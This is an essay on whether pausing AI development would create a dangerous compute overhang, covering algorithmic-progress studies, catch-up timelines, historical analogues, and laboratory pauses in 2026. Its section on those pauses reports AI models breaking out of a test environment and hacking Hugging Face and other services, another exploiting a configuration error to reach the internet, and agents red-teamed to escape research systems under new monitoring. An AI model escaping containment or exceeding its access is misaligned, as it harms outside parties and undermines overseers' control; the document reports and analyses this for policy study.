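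### Algorithmic progress without larger training runs

The estimate of a 27-fold gain from algorithms assumes that methods improve threefold a year while the largest training runs stay the same size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

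Researchers began with a small modern language model, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components each saved less than half the computation. Together, all the tested improvements made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an older design, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Including published estimates for other improvements brought the total to about 76 times, far short of a 22,000-fold gain.

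The team then compared two designs across a range of sizes: the Transformer, introduced in 2017 and the basis of today's language models, and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. If this trend continues, the advantage reaches 352 times at the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, which was well below that of the year's largest runs. Better advice on dividing computation between a bigger model and more training data adds a factor of 3.7, and this gain also increases with scale.

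Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The two improvements that depend on scale make up 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of better methods may therefore have come from using a few good methods in ever larger runs. The researchers conclude that limits on compute, including regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

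Their results also cast doubt on the yearly growth rates. Suppose developers train larger models each year with the same design, a Transformer that uses only some of its parts for each word. Measured against an LSTM, this design seems to become about 63% more efficient every year, because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs grow. But it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout, so developers who already use Transformers don't get the 63% yearly improvement.

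The improvements that did not depend on scale add up to a factor of only 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. At that rate, three years under a cap would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.3, instead of 27. The 1.3 estimate is probably too low. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tiny by current standards, and extended the trends to much larger runs. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an earlier version of the paper gave the Transformer an advantage of about 91 times at 2017 scale, while the current version gives 77. The study also ends in 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent work on training models to reason through problems step by step.

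Researchers could also invent another design as important as the Transformer during a pause, and they may not need a record-sized training run to do it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 training improvements used in Llama and DeepSeek, two openly available model families. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. The inventors of the Transformer ran all their experiments on one machine with eight much older chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

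The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett counts improvements without weighing how much each one saves, while Gundlach and colleagues find that a few account for most of the gain. Barnett also leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. Like AI Impacts, Gundlach and colleagues think researchers confined to small runs might overlook methods that help in large ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) is consistent with both studies, finding that improvements that don't depend on compute can give gains of up to 3.5 times but that the most valuable improvements do depend on it.

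How much a cap slows research depends on its level. A cap set at the size of today's largest run would still let researchers test new methods at very large scale. They would lose only the extra benefit of even larger runs, so their methods would probably improve by less than threefold a year, but by well over 9%. Barnett also found that the computation used to develop new methods has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so a cap that hardly affects research at first could become a real obstacle later. After the cap ends, a method invented under it may save more computation in a larger run than it did in a small one, which would add to the jump from the unused hardware.

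### The overhang that exists without a pause

Some of the capacity in these calculations would be available even if nobody paused. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes a ramp-up phase from a ramped-up phase. During the ramp-up, training runs grow because developers spend more on them and because computation gets cheaper. The ramp-up ends when the leading developer is spending as much as it is willing to. After that, runs grow much more slowly, mainly through cheaper computation.

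Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on its largest run but could raise $5 billion at any time, enough for a run five times as large. After a three-year pause, the same $5 billion would buy 3.3 times as much computation, so the developer could jump to a run about 16 times as large as its last one. Only the factor of 3.3 would come from the pause, since the developer had the factor of 5 before it began, though most people would call the whole 16 the overhang from the pause. If the developer had already been spending the full $5 billion, the possible jump would be 3.3 times, all of it created by the pause.

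Gloor applies this to the claim that larger training runs now would make progress slower and safer later. Spending more now helps only if AI capable of transforming society arrives after the ramp-up in spending. If it arrives during the ramp-up, faster progress now mainly brings it sooner, because developers could still increase spending suddenly and by a lot. Opponents of a pause must therefore either be confident that such AI is out of reach until the ramp-up ends, or accept a worse outcome if it comes early in exchange for a better one if it comes late.

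Gloor's point is weaker if developers have spare money but not spare chips. A company with $4 billion to spare can't immediately turn it into computing capacity if the chips and data centre it needs haven't been built. A long pause would give it time to get both, so the hardware would be ready on the day the pause ends. How quickly developers could use that hardware is a separate question.

The leading companies' rapid growth in compute may not last much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could still grow by taking over chips that others use now. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the industry each year would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, quadrupling their compute every year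 would require total investment in AI infrastructure to more than double annually. That investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

If investors stay as cautious as they became in November 2026, the ramp-up could end sooner and at a lower level of spending. Without a pause, developers would then have less room for a sudden increase, so a pause would account for more of any jump that followed it. But the same caution would limit chip purchases during the pause, so the jump would be smaller.

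## How fast developers could catch up afterwards

Suppose a three-year pause ends and a developer owns enough hardware for a training run sixteen times as large as its last. *Cruxes for overhang*, which Zach Stein-Perlman wrote for AI Impacts, compares two simple models of what happens next. In one, progress resumes at the old rate, so every later model arrives three years late. In the other, the underlying capabilities curve keeps rising during the pause and developers return to it afterwards, so the delay disappears. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie between the two but doesn't know where.

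If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent rate for the world's AI hardware, it grows about sixteenfold during a three-year pause. If a developer's training runs then resume growing at that rate, it needs another three years to reach a run sixteen times the size of its last one before the pause. If it can jump straight to the size it would have reached without the pause, it can start that run at once. If its engineers can manage a fourfold increase each year, it reaches that run two years after the pause, which shortens the delay from three years to two.

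The old-rate model leaves out work that companies finish during the pause, such as buying chips and building data centres. In the curve model, that hardware is the only limit on developers, although they also learn from each run how to do the next. Stein-Perlman is similarly uncertain about money. Developers might be able to turn a large budget efficiently into computation, with computation alone determining capability, or they might gain almost nothing from spending on a run far larger than any before it. He again expects something in between.

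The two models also have opposite implications for a company that pauses alone. If progress resumes at the old rate, the company's lead permanently shrinks by the length of the pause. If progress returns to the curve, the company regains the lead it lost. Someone who warns that the company would permanently lose its lead and also leap forward after the pause is relying on both models at once.

### From spare chips to a stronger model

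The actual speed of catch-up lies somewhere between the models' estimates. It depends on how much work it takes to turn spare chips into a better AI system, and on how much of that work developers can do before the pause ends.

Developers first need the chips in one cluster, because thousands of chips constantly exchange results in an ordinary training run and need very fast connections. Chips that serve customers can sit in many separate buildings, because each request needs only a few of them. A company that bought chips to serve customers may have to lay new cables between sites, or move equipment, before it can train one model on all of its chips. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors for its largest training run, which produced GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A run that did sixteen times as much computation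 in the same time would need more than 1.6 million such chips, or more than 500,000 if each chip were three times as fast.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to spread across separate groups of chips. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, which these groups can run before sending the results to a central cluster. Chips used to answer customers' requests during the pause are well suited to this work, so developers could convert them to reinforcement learning sooner than to other kinds of training.

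Before a large run, developers test the design on a series of smaller models and use the trend to choose settings for the big one. More hardware lets them run many tests at once, but the series still takes several rounds because the results at one size guide the choices at the next. Stein-Perlman gives a run a tenth of the size as an example of a useful stepping stone, and a sixteenfold jump is only slightly more than one such step. Under a training-compute cap, developers could keep practising at the old maximum size. After a halt to all capability research, nobody would have trained a large model for three years, and some of the people who knew how would have left.

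A run with sixteen times the computation also needs about four times as much data, under a common rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are collections of tasks with a way to score each attempt. People can prepare both while others build the cluster, and existing models can help.

The main training run consists of many small updates to the model, each starting from the result of the last. More chips can shorten each update, but only up to a point, so developers mostly use extra chips to train a bigger model in about the same time.

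Some faults appear only when the whole cluster is running. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 500,000 chips would be interrupted about every six minutes. Engineers can save their progress and restart quickly, and OpenAI's run for Astra shows that they can manage more than 100,000 chips. But they have to solve such problems on the large cluster, some of them during the run.

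Developers test the finished model last, so testing delays its release but not its creation. Testing therefore gives little protection against risks that arise inside the company, such as theft of the model or its escape from the test environment.

| Step | What it has to wait for | Does more hardware shorten it? | Possible under a training-compute cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting a large cluster | Chips, power and cables | No | Yes |
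| Small experiments | Results at the size below | Partly | Yes, up to the cap |
| Data and environments | Little | Partly, if models help | Yes |
| Main run | All of the above | Partly | No |
| Debugging at full size | The cluster and the run | No | Only in part |
| Testing the new model | A trained model | Partly | No |

A developer that knew when a cap would end could finish the first three steps beforehand. If the remaining steps took six months, it would have its sixteenfold model half a year after the cap ended, rather than three years after at the old rate. That would bring it almost fully back to the curve. After a full stop, which also prevents anyone from adding chips, the developer would have to complete every step, starting with building data centres, which takes about two years. So premise 3, that developers turn accumulated computing power into better models quickly, is most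 plausible after a training-compute cap with a known end date.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems already do some of the work in these steps. OpenAI estimates that its AI agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, according to Rodriguez (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and said in November that models could not yet create their successors without people but might be able to soon.

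OpenAI's figure measures the amount of work, which may differ greatly from its value. An agent's three days of work could be routine code that a researcher would never have bothered to write.

Even AI that was very good at research would speed up only part of the sequence. Suppose the sequence takes twelve months. People spend six of them writing code, building environments and looking for faults, and the other six go on installing equipment and waiting for training runs. If AI doubled the speed of the human work, the total would fall to nine months, and if it made that work ten times as fast, the total would still be 6.6 months. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. METR's result doesn't contradict it, because models can improve twice as fast without being built any faster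 if each new one is a bigger advance.

AI systems that do research could also design better experiments and so need fewer rounds of them. Rodriguez imagines a company whose AI can do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies working in parallel around the clock. A month's pause at that stage would prevent as much research as several months produce at today's pace. If every company had paused, each would also end the pause with far more chips to run those copies on.

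But without the pause, better AI systems would have been using the same chips to do research. Research by AI systems is therefore no reason to expect developers to overtake the curve. It does remove some of the human delays that would otherwise keep them below it, which moves the likely outcome towards Stein-Perlman's second model.

How fast developers could catch up depends on what the pause forbids. Under a cap on training compute, AI agents could spend three years preparing data, code and environments for the first large run afterwards. A halt to capability research would have to stop both people and AI agents from doing this work.

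### Overhangs in other technologies

No one has yet observed a long pause in AI followed by a restart, so Jeffrey Heninger looked for comparable events in other technologies in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* He counted a case if something external, such as a war or a law, stopped a technology's progress while its main input kept improving, and if the better input then made progress unusually fast after the halt. The input might be engines for cars or steel for large structures.

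Heninger used 21 case studies from an AI Impacts project on sudden technological advances, and a database of 135 technologies that mostly records cost and output over time. He searched several hundred graphs for a clear trend followed by a halt and then rapid growth back to the trend. He also considered products that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War shifted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and speeds rose little before 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Heninger points out that few people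 put much money into the record, so developers of a more important technology might have adopted an advance like the jet engine sooner and made smoother progress.

Progress in optical cables halted and then returned fully to the trend, which fits the expected pattern better. Heninger excluded them because the halt came from the technology itself. The delayed generation needed three major changes at once, while each earlier generation had needed one. Particle accelerators likewise advanced in bursts as one design reached its limits and another replaced it.

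American Prohibition lasted from 1920 to 1933 and then ended completely, and industrial methods kept improving during the ban. Heninger found no usable figures for the cost of producing alcohol before and after it. People drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though cost is only one influence on drinking.

Readers of the study proposed another case, the warship limits that the great powers agreed in Washington in 1922 and abandoned after 1936. The United States built few large ships under the treaty, while aircraft improved greatly. During the Second World War it built aircraft carriers very quickly. One reader counted a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one and calculated that American carrier strength grew more than eightfold by 1945.

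Heninger looked at figures for total naval tonnage, which seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. A naval-history writer then persuaded him not to trust the figures. They mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserve ships, and in places seemed wrong by a factor of ten. The writer also argued that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, and would not have had more than thirty large carriers in 1945 without such a war.

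The reader's main point is still right despite the bad data, since better aircraft did make the new ships more useful than those of the 1920s. But the eightfold growth came mostly from a country spending far more on its navy. So output can surge after a restriction if a crisis raises spending at the same time. If an international crisis ended an AI pause, a similar surge might follow, and the accumulated chips would explain only part of it.

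Heninger found no good example of an overhang in another technology. He thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if the pause ended at all, though he considers an overhang plausible enough to worry about. This is moderate evidence against the curve model. Most of the several hundred graphs don't test the model, because most technologies never go through an externally imposed halt while their main input keeps improving.

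A reader commenting on the AI Impacts study raised the main objection to applying its result to AI. Progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so halting that research leaves little to exploit later. But AI progress may depend mostly on computation, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Another reader thought the history of machine learning already provided examples, because researchers had often broken records soon after better hardware let them try new methods.

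Heninger partly anticipates this. Record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engines keep improving even when no one is building such cars. AI developers, by contrast, are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so chips would probably improve more slowly if developers bought fewer of them. Under a cap on training compute, though, customers who pay to use existing models would help fund chip development, as air forces funded jet engine development. If a pause also stopped the use of existing models from growing, the comparison with jet engines would mostly fail.

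### How pauses end

Premise 2 is that a pause ends, and ends abruptly. Heninger doubts that laws normally work like this, and expects most temporary bans to be extended or replaced by other restrictions. The coalition that passed a ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, and by then it is defending the existing rule. The industry that opposes the ban has less money and influence than before.

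His example is research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to voluntarily put off some types of these experiments. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Authorities later relaxed some of the guidelines, but the rules remain stricter than before 1974.

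Even if a ban ended completely, the field might not recover at once. Heninger thinks investors might return quickly, but he doubts that the enthusiasm that attracts them would fully recover. Researchers who left for other work would take longer to win back. He also cites nuclear power, whose costs fell in the 1960s before regulation raised them. Its advocates hope that looser rules would bring back 1960s costs, but they don't expect costs to fall at once to where the old trend would have led by now.

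Stein-Perlman thinks a sudden end to a cap on training compute is plausible but far from inevitable. Heninger's arguments apply less well to promises between governments, which one side can withdraw suddenly.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. No treaty required them to stop, and President Eisenhower said at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and more than fifty others by early November, including one of about 50 megatons that remains the largest human-made explosion.

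This case is evidence against the view that temporary halts fade out gradually or that progress resumes only at its old rate. The Soviet Union carried out about 59 tests in 1961, nearly all of them in those ten weeks, compared with 34 in all of 1958. The two superpowers together carried out about 175 tests in 1962, compared with 111 in 1958.

Whether the United States and the Soviet Union made up for the time lost to their moratorium on nuclear testing depends on the year used for comparison. They carried out about 244 tests from 1959 to 1962, little more than half the 444 they would have carried out at the 1958 pace. But that pace was unusually high because both countries had hurried to finish tests before the moratorium. In 1957 they carried out 48 tests, which would have made 192 over four years, so by that measure they more than caught up. The number of tests is also a poor measure of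 how much weapons improved.

Accumulated hardware explains little of the burst of Soviet nuclear tests in 1961. The United States had roughly nine times as many warheads that year, yet it was slower to resume full-scale testing. It began with small underground explosions in mid-September and did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union had chosen when to resume and had new designs and test sites ready. President Kennedy complained in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret during the negotiations, and said the United States would not accept another moratorium without inspections.

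The moratorium banned explosions but let weapons laboratories keep designing bombs, much as a training-compute cap would let developers keep planning larger runs. The Soviet Union could move so quickly because it had prepared. But a nuclear explosion lasts an instant, while a large training run takes months even when the developer has everything ready. AI developers could therefore prepare just as thoroughly and still take longer to complete their runs than the Soviet Union took to carry out its tests.

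### The laboratories' own pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as well as four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let some of the work resume after case-by-case review. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

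OpenAI used many of the chips for other work. It continued smaller training runs and tests of its models' behaviour, and prioritised safety research when moving work to the more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also devoted more computation to understanding how its models reason and act. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the models it monitored. OpenAI gave no figure for idle hardware, but admitted that the security work had caused great cost and delays to its frontier research.

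OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra two days later. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so the release doesn't show how quickly that run recovered lost time. The stricter monitoring remained in place, which resembles what happened to DNA research after the 1974 halt.

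The September pause covered more but lasted only eleven days. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, so OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. OpenAI used part of the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. Some of the hardware was therefore used for security research while training was paused. The accounts of the restart describe safer systems but don't measure whether capabilities then improved faster than before.

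In November, Anthropic began a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay has not ended yet. Anthropic plans to start the pretraining run in January, but will wait longer if it is dissatisfied with its progress on security.

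The company has also moved dozens of people from its training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving well over 100 in total, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Unless they return, fewer people will be working on capabilities when the large run begins. According to UA.News, smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay but by no means all. His forecast falls between Stein-Perlman's two models, though he has an interest in presenting the delay as a serious setback.

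Outsiders can't easily check that forecast. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the run, so outsiders can't verify how far it moved. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. It also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The newsletter's author still believes something was delayed, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

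All these pauses were too short to create much of an overhang. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases by about 3% in eleven days, 4% in two weeks and 11% in six weeks. In the three-year pause at the start of this section, it increased sixteenfold. Even if developers caught up completely after a six-week pause, this would look like a new model arriving a month and a half earlier than expected, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation in release dates. The speed of AI progress was also changing during 2026, so there was no steady trend for comparison.

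## Whether steady early progress is safer than fast late progress

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* presents a thought experiment in which models gain ten points over ten periods. On the steady path, they gain one point per period, while on the delayed path they gain all ten in the last period. The number of points at which models become dangerous determines how long the pause delays the danger and how much study time is lost.

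| Danger begins at | Periods until danger, steady path | Periods until danger, delayed path | Periods with models between 1 and the danger level, steady path | The same, delayed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 7 | 9.7 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.2 | 1 | 0.1 |

If danger begins at 10, the pause does not delay it, and researchers lose about eight of their nine periods with intermediate models. If it begins at 2, the pause delays it by more than seven periods, and researchers lose less than one period of study. Opponents of a pause therefore need at least a rough idea of where danger begins, and some reason to think it is high on the scale. The delayed path also shortens the time people live alongside dangerous models, which lowers what researchers call state hazard. But its one large jump may raise the step hazard, the risk of moving to a more capable model.

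A single danger level is a simplification. In July 2026, OpenAI's models could already break into other companies' systems, which is dangerous but far from the loss of human control that most people in this debate fear.

The steady path's advantage also depends largely on the assumption that developers recover every lost point. If they gain only four points in the tenth period and one in each period after that, models reach 10 in period 16, and researchers have 6.75 periods with intermediate models instead of 9. The pause then delays danger by six periods and shortens the time for study by 2.25, a trade many people would accept.

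Finally, steady progress helps researchers prepare only if what they learn from models at levels 3, 6 and 9 still holds at 10. If none of it does, they arrive equally unprepared on both paths, and only the delay matters. The post argues that even if the lessons carry over, a pause helps most if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. A three-year pause therefore offers a great deal to someone who expects superintelligence within two years, but little to someone who thinks it is decades away.

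### What researchers learn from advanced models

Belrose's case for premise 5 rests on feedback. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. If progress is gradual, they can also use well-tested models from one generation to help correct the next. After a sudden jump, the new model may be far more capable than anything they could use to check it.

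She thinks this feedback works especially well on AI. Developers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain, and the training procedure calculates how to adjust each number to improve the model's score. She also argues that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and mostly produced theory, much of which she considers useless or misleading. Once they had capable language models, they developed practical methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

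This history is good evidence that researchers needed language models of some kind. It is weaker evidence about a pause today, because researchers would still have far better models than they had in 2020. They would go without the next generation of models, and its extra value could be large or small.

In 2023, Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned. The attacks by OpenAI's later models on other companies in July 2026 partly support her case, because OpenAI could not have learned from them if governments had stopped progress at GPT-4. But they also weaken her case, because GPT-4's good behaviour turned out to be a poor guide to what later models would do.

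Strong models can also do safety work themselves. OpenAI reported that its agents found security flaws during its September pause, though this is only one company's account of its own work. The example also shows that researchers keep their existing models during a pause. Under a training-compute cap, developers could use the accumulating chips to run many more of these agents on safety problems.

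So the value of extra time late in development depends on how much more the next models would help with safety research. The figures from OpenAI and METR on AI assistance can't be used to estimate this, because neither measures progress in safety research. AI may help safety research less than it helps capabilities research, because it is often hard to tell whether a safety method has worked. It may also help safety research more, if agents are good at finding faults in other agents.

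People outside the laboratories could also benefit from time with intermediate models. One reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* wanted society to adopt, as fast as possible, any model that isn't catastrophically dangerous, so that people could use it to defend against later ones. Bostrom raises the related worry that, after a pause, the world would have had no chance to adapt to weaker AI. A critic replied in the discussion of his paper that people are already adapting to today's systems, and that a pause would leave those systems in place.

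### Work that needs time more than models

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their web page *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* that alignment requires serial effort, meaning work in which each step depends on the one before. If a theory of how AI systems form goals needs ten such steps of six months each, it will take five years whether ten people work on it or a thousand. A shorter final period with better models helps only if those models shorten the individual steps.

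AI systems might speed up serial safety research, in which each step depends on the one before. An AI that thinks much faster than a person could get through several steps in a month. But people would have to decide whether to trust its results, and if they doubt the AI's own motives, checking its theory of AI motives could take longer than any other step. The argument for serial effort is therefore strongest for work that people must understand themselves. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of safety research this is.

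Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that progress would stay steady. An AI that at first needs a large share of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand AIs smarter than people could soon follow. In that case, steady progress would end in a jump too, and experience with weaker models would cover only the period before the jump.

Institutions also need time to draft and debate laws, hire inspectors, and negotiate with other governments. Better models can speed up some of the paperwork, but they don't bring elections forward or make rival states trust each other sooner. But institutions often act only after something has gone wrong in public. If nothing visibly changes during a pause, lawmakers may spend the extra months on other subjects.

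Whether lessons carry over also depends on what developers build after the pause. One reader of the 2023 post observed that language models are comparatively easy to oversee because much of their reasoning appears in the text they write. A halt to large training runs might push developers towards designs that are harder to read, and researchers would then have to start again. The same reader acknowledged that a pause could instead help oversight, because developers might spend it building better tools around existing models, while further progress on the models themselves could make their text a less reliable guide to their reasoning.

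Another reader expected the real danger to come from a new design inspired by the brain. If so, researchers would learn little about that design from larger language models, and pausing work on those models would do little to prevent the danger.

### Twelve early months against seven late ones

An overhang reduces the time researchers have for safety work only if developers exploit the accumulated chips in less time than the last stretch before dangerous AI would otherwise have taken. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* applies this to people who already expect that stretch to be short, perhaps a couple of years. On their view, an overhang would take away much of that time only if developers exploited it within months, or a year at most.

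Suppose the last stretch of development before dangerous models would have taken 18 months, and a 12-month pause before that stretch shortens it to 11. Safety researchers gain 12 early months and lose 7 late ones, so dangerous models arrive 5 months later. The pause sets back safety work if a late month is worth more than about 1.7 early months.

Under these figures, safety work that can be done at any time, such as writing a law or proving a theorem, gains the full 5 months of delay, while work that requires advanced models loses 7 months. If all safety work were of these two kinds and equally productive per month, the pause would do net harm once more than about 42% of the valuable work required advanced models.

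Advanced models might instead make all safety work more productive. If they made it 50% more productive, the 7 late months would be worth 10.5 early ones, and the pause would still help slightly. If they doubled productivity, the late months would be worth 14 early ones, and the pause would be slightly harmful. A fairly small disagreement about how much the next models will help can therefore reverse the conclusion.

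The number of people working on safety matters as much as their productivity. In the last stretch, companies may put their best staff and most of their AI agents into racing each other to the next model. A pause can free some of them for safety work, as Anthropic's delay did. If a pause doubled monthly safety effort, the 12 early months would produce as much safety work as 24 ordinary ones, and the pause would do harm only if a late month were worth more than about 3.4 ordinary early months. This advantage disappears if companies use the pause to prepare their next large run, as a training-compute cap would allow.

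This method overstates the value of very long pauses. Researchers can't lose more than the 18 late months they would have had. If a late month is worth three early ones, those 18 months are worth 54 early months, so any pause longer than four and a half years would appear to gain more than it could lose. But the tenth year of work on the same models would probably teach researchers much less than the first. Researchers probably also need some time with advanced models, however long the pause, because without it they couldn't check whether methods developed on old models worked on new ones before dangerous models arrived.

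Someone who expects the last stretch to take ten years without a pause has more to lose from pausing than someone who expects it to take 18 months. The post calls such a slow approach implausible but says it offers no argument for this.

### Pausing close to the dangerous level

These calculations assume that the pause comes before the final stage of development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a delay is most valuable once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on its predecessors and guess which methods will still apply. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, correct it and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

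After AGI, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then several years of progress at about the pre-AGI rate. He expects progress to be very slow after that, because only the hardest problems will remain. In most of the cases he calculates, the best delay after AGI lasts from a few months to a few years.

Suppose AGI would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe, and a year of safety work would remove a tenth of that risk if done before AGI arrives but half if done in the first year after. A one-year pause now would lower the risk to 36%, while a one-year pause after AGI arrives would lower it to 20%. These figures are invented, and Bostrom also assumes his rates of safety progress rather than measuring them. Anyone who thinks researchers would learn little from the finished system can choose rates that favour an early pause.

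A late pause also limits how much research time an overhang can eliminate, because less development time remains. If developers stop for 12 months with 3 months of the 18-month stretch left, researchers gain a year with nearly the best safe models. They would lose only 3 months even if developers then completed the remaining steps at once. With 9 months left, the same pause would still give researchers a net gain of at least 3 months with advanced models.

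The right moment to stop is hard to recognise. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten, so a few tests can hardly tell them apart. The tests are much better at detecting systems that are almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Developers would therefore have to stop well before reaching the level they fear.

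A late pause would also have to restrict more than training compute. If existing models are just below the dangerous level, better methods could produce a model above it without exceeding the legal compute limit. Near-AGI systems could make the pause itself dangerous, for example by helping people create biological weapons or by provoking a war, which is why Bostrom prefers a short pause. Little hardware would accumulate during a short pause. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the amount of hardware would grow by about 60% in six months, although the added chips could run AI systems that do AI research.

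Bostrom lists the overhang among fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He adds a more extreme case, in which the pause lasts until people can build dangerous models on consumer hardware and governments can no longer control them. One critic replied that such a pause would have failed, since a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms and last until people agreed that continuing was safe. The critic avoids the overhang by describing a stricter policy, but doesn't show that governments could enforce it.

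None of Bostrom's calculations includes an overhang. They take the time before AGI as given or allow the decision-maker to shorten it, so they don't show whether an early pause would make the later one less effective. In the example above, pausing at both times would lower the risk to 18%.

Some people may oppose an early pause because they would rather pause late. If developers or governments can stop just before the dangerous level, they could also stop there after an early pause and restore the time that the overhang took away. If they can't stop there, a late pause isn't an option. Preferring only the late pause therefore requires believing that an early one makes it harder to stop again. One reason to believe this, given by Bostrom, is that people may decide a pause made too early was pointless and refuse the next one.

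### Whose interests count

Bostrom recommends hurrying towards AGI and then pausing once it exists, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His case for hurrying depends heavily on considering only people alive today, and he leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a well-behaved superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

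In his simplest comparison, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it. The second figure is their life expectancy if their risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, building superintelligence immediately raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If success added only 20 years, that threshold would be about 33%.

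His later models allow people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. They also give less weight to distant years and to each additional year of an already long life, and treat life after AGI as twice as good as life now. The appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times, starting from a moment when developers could launch AGI:

| Reduction in risk per year of safety work | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
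|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | 4 days | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
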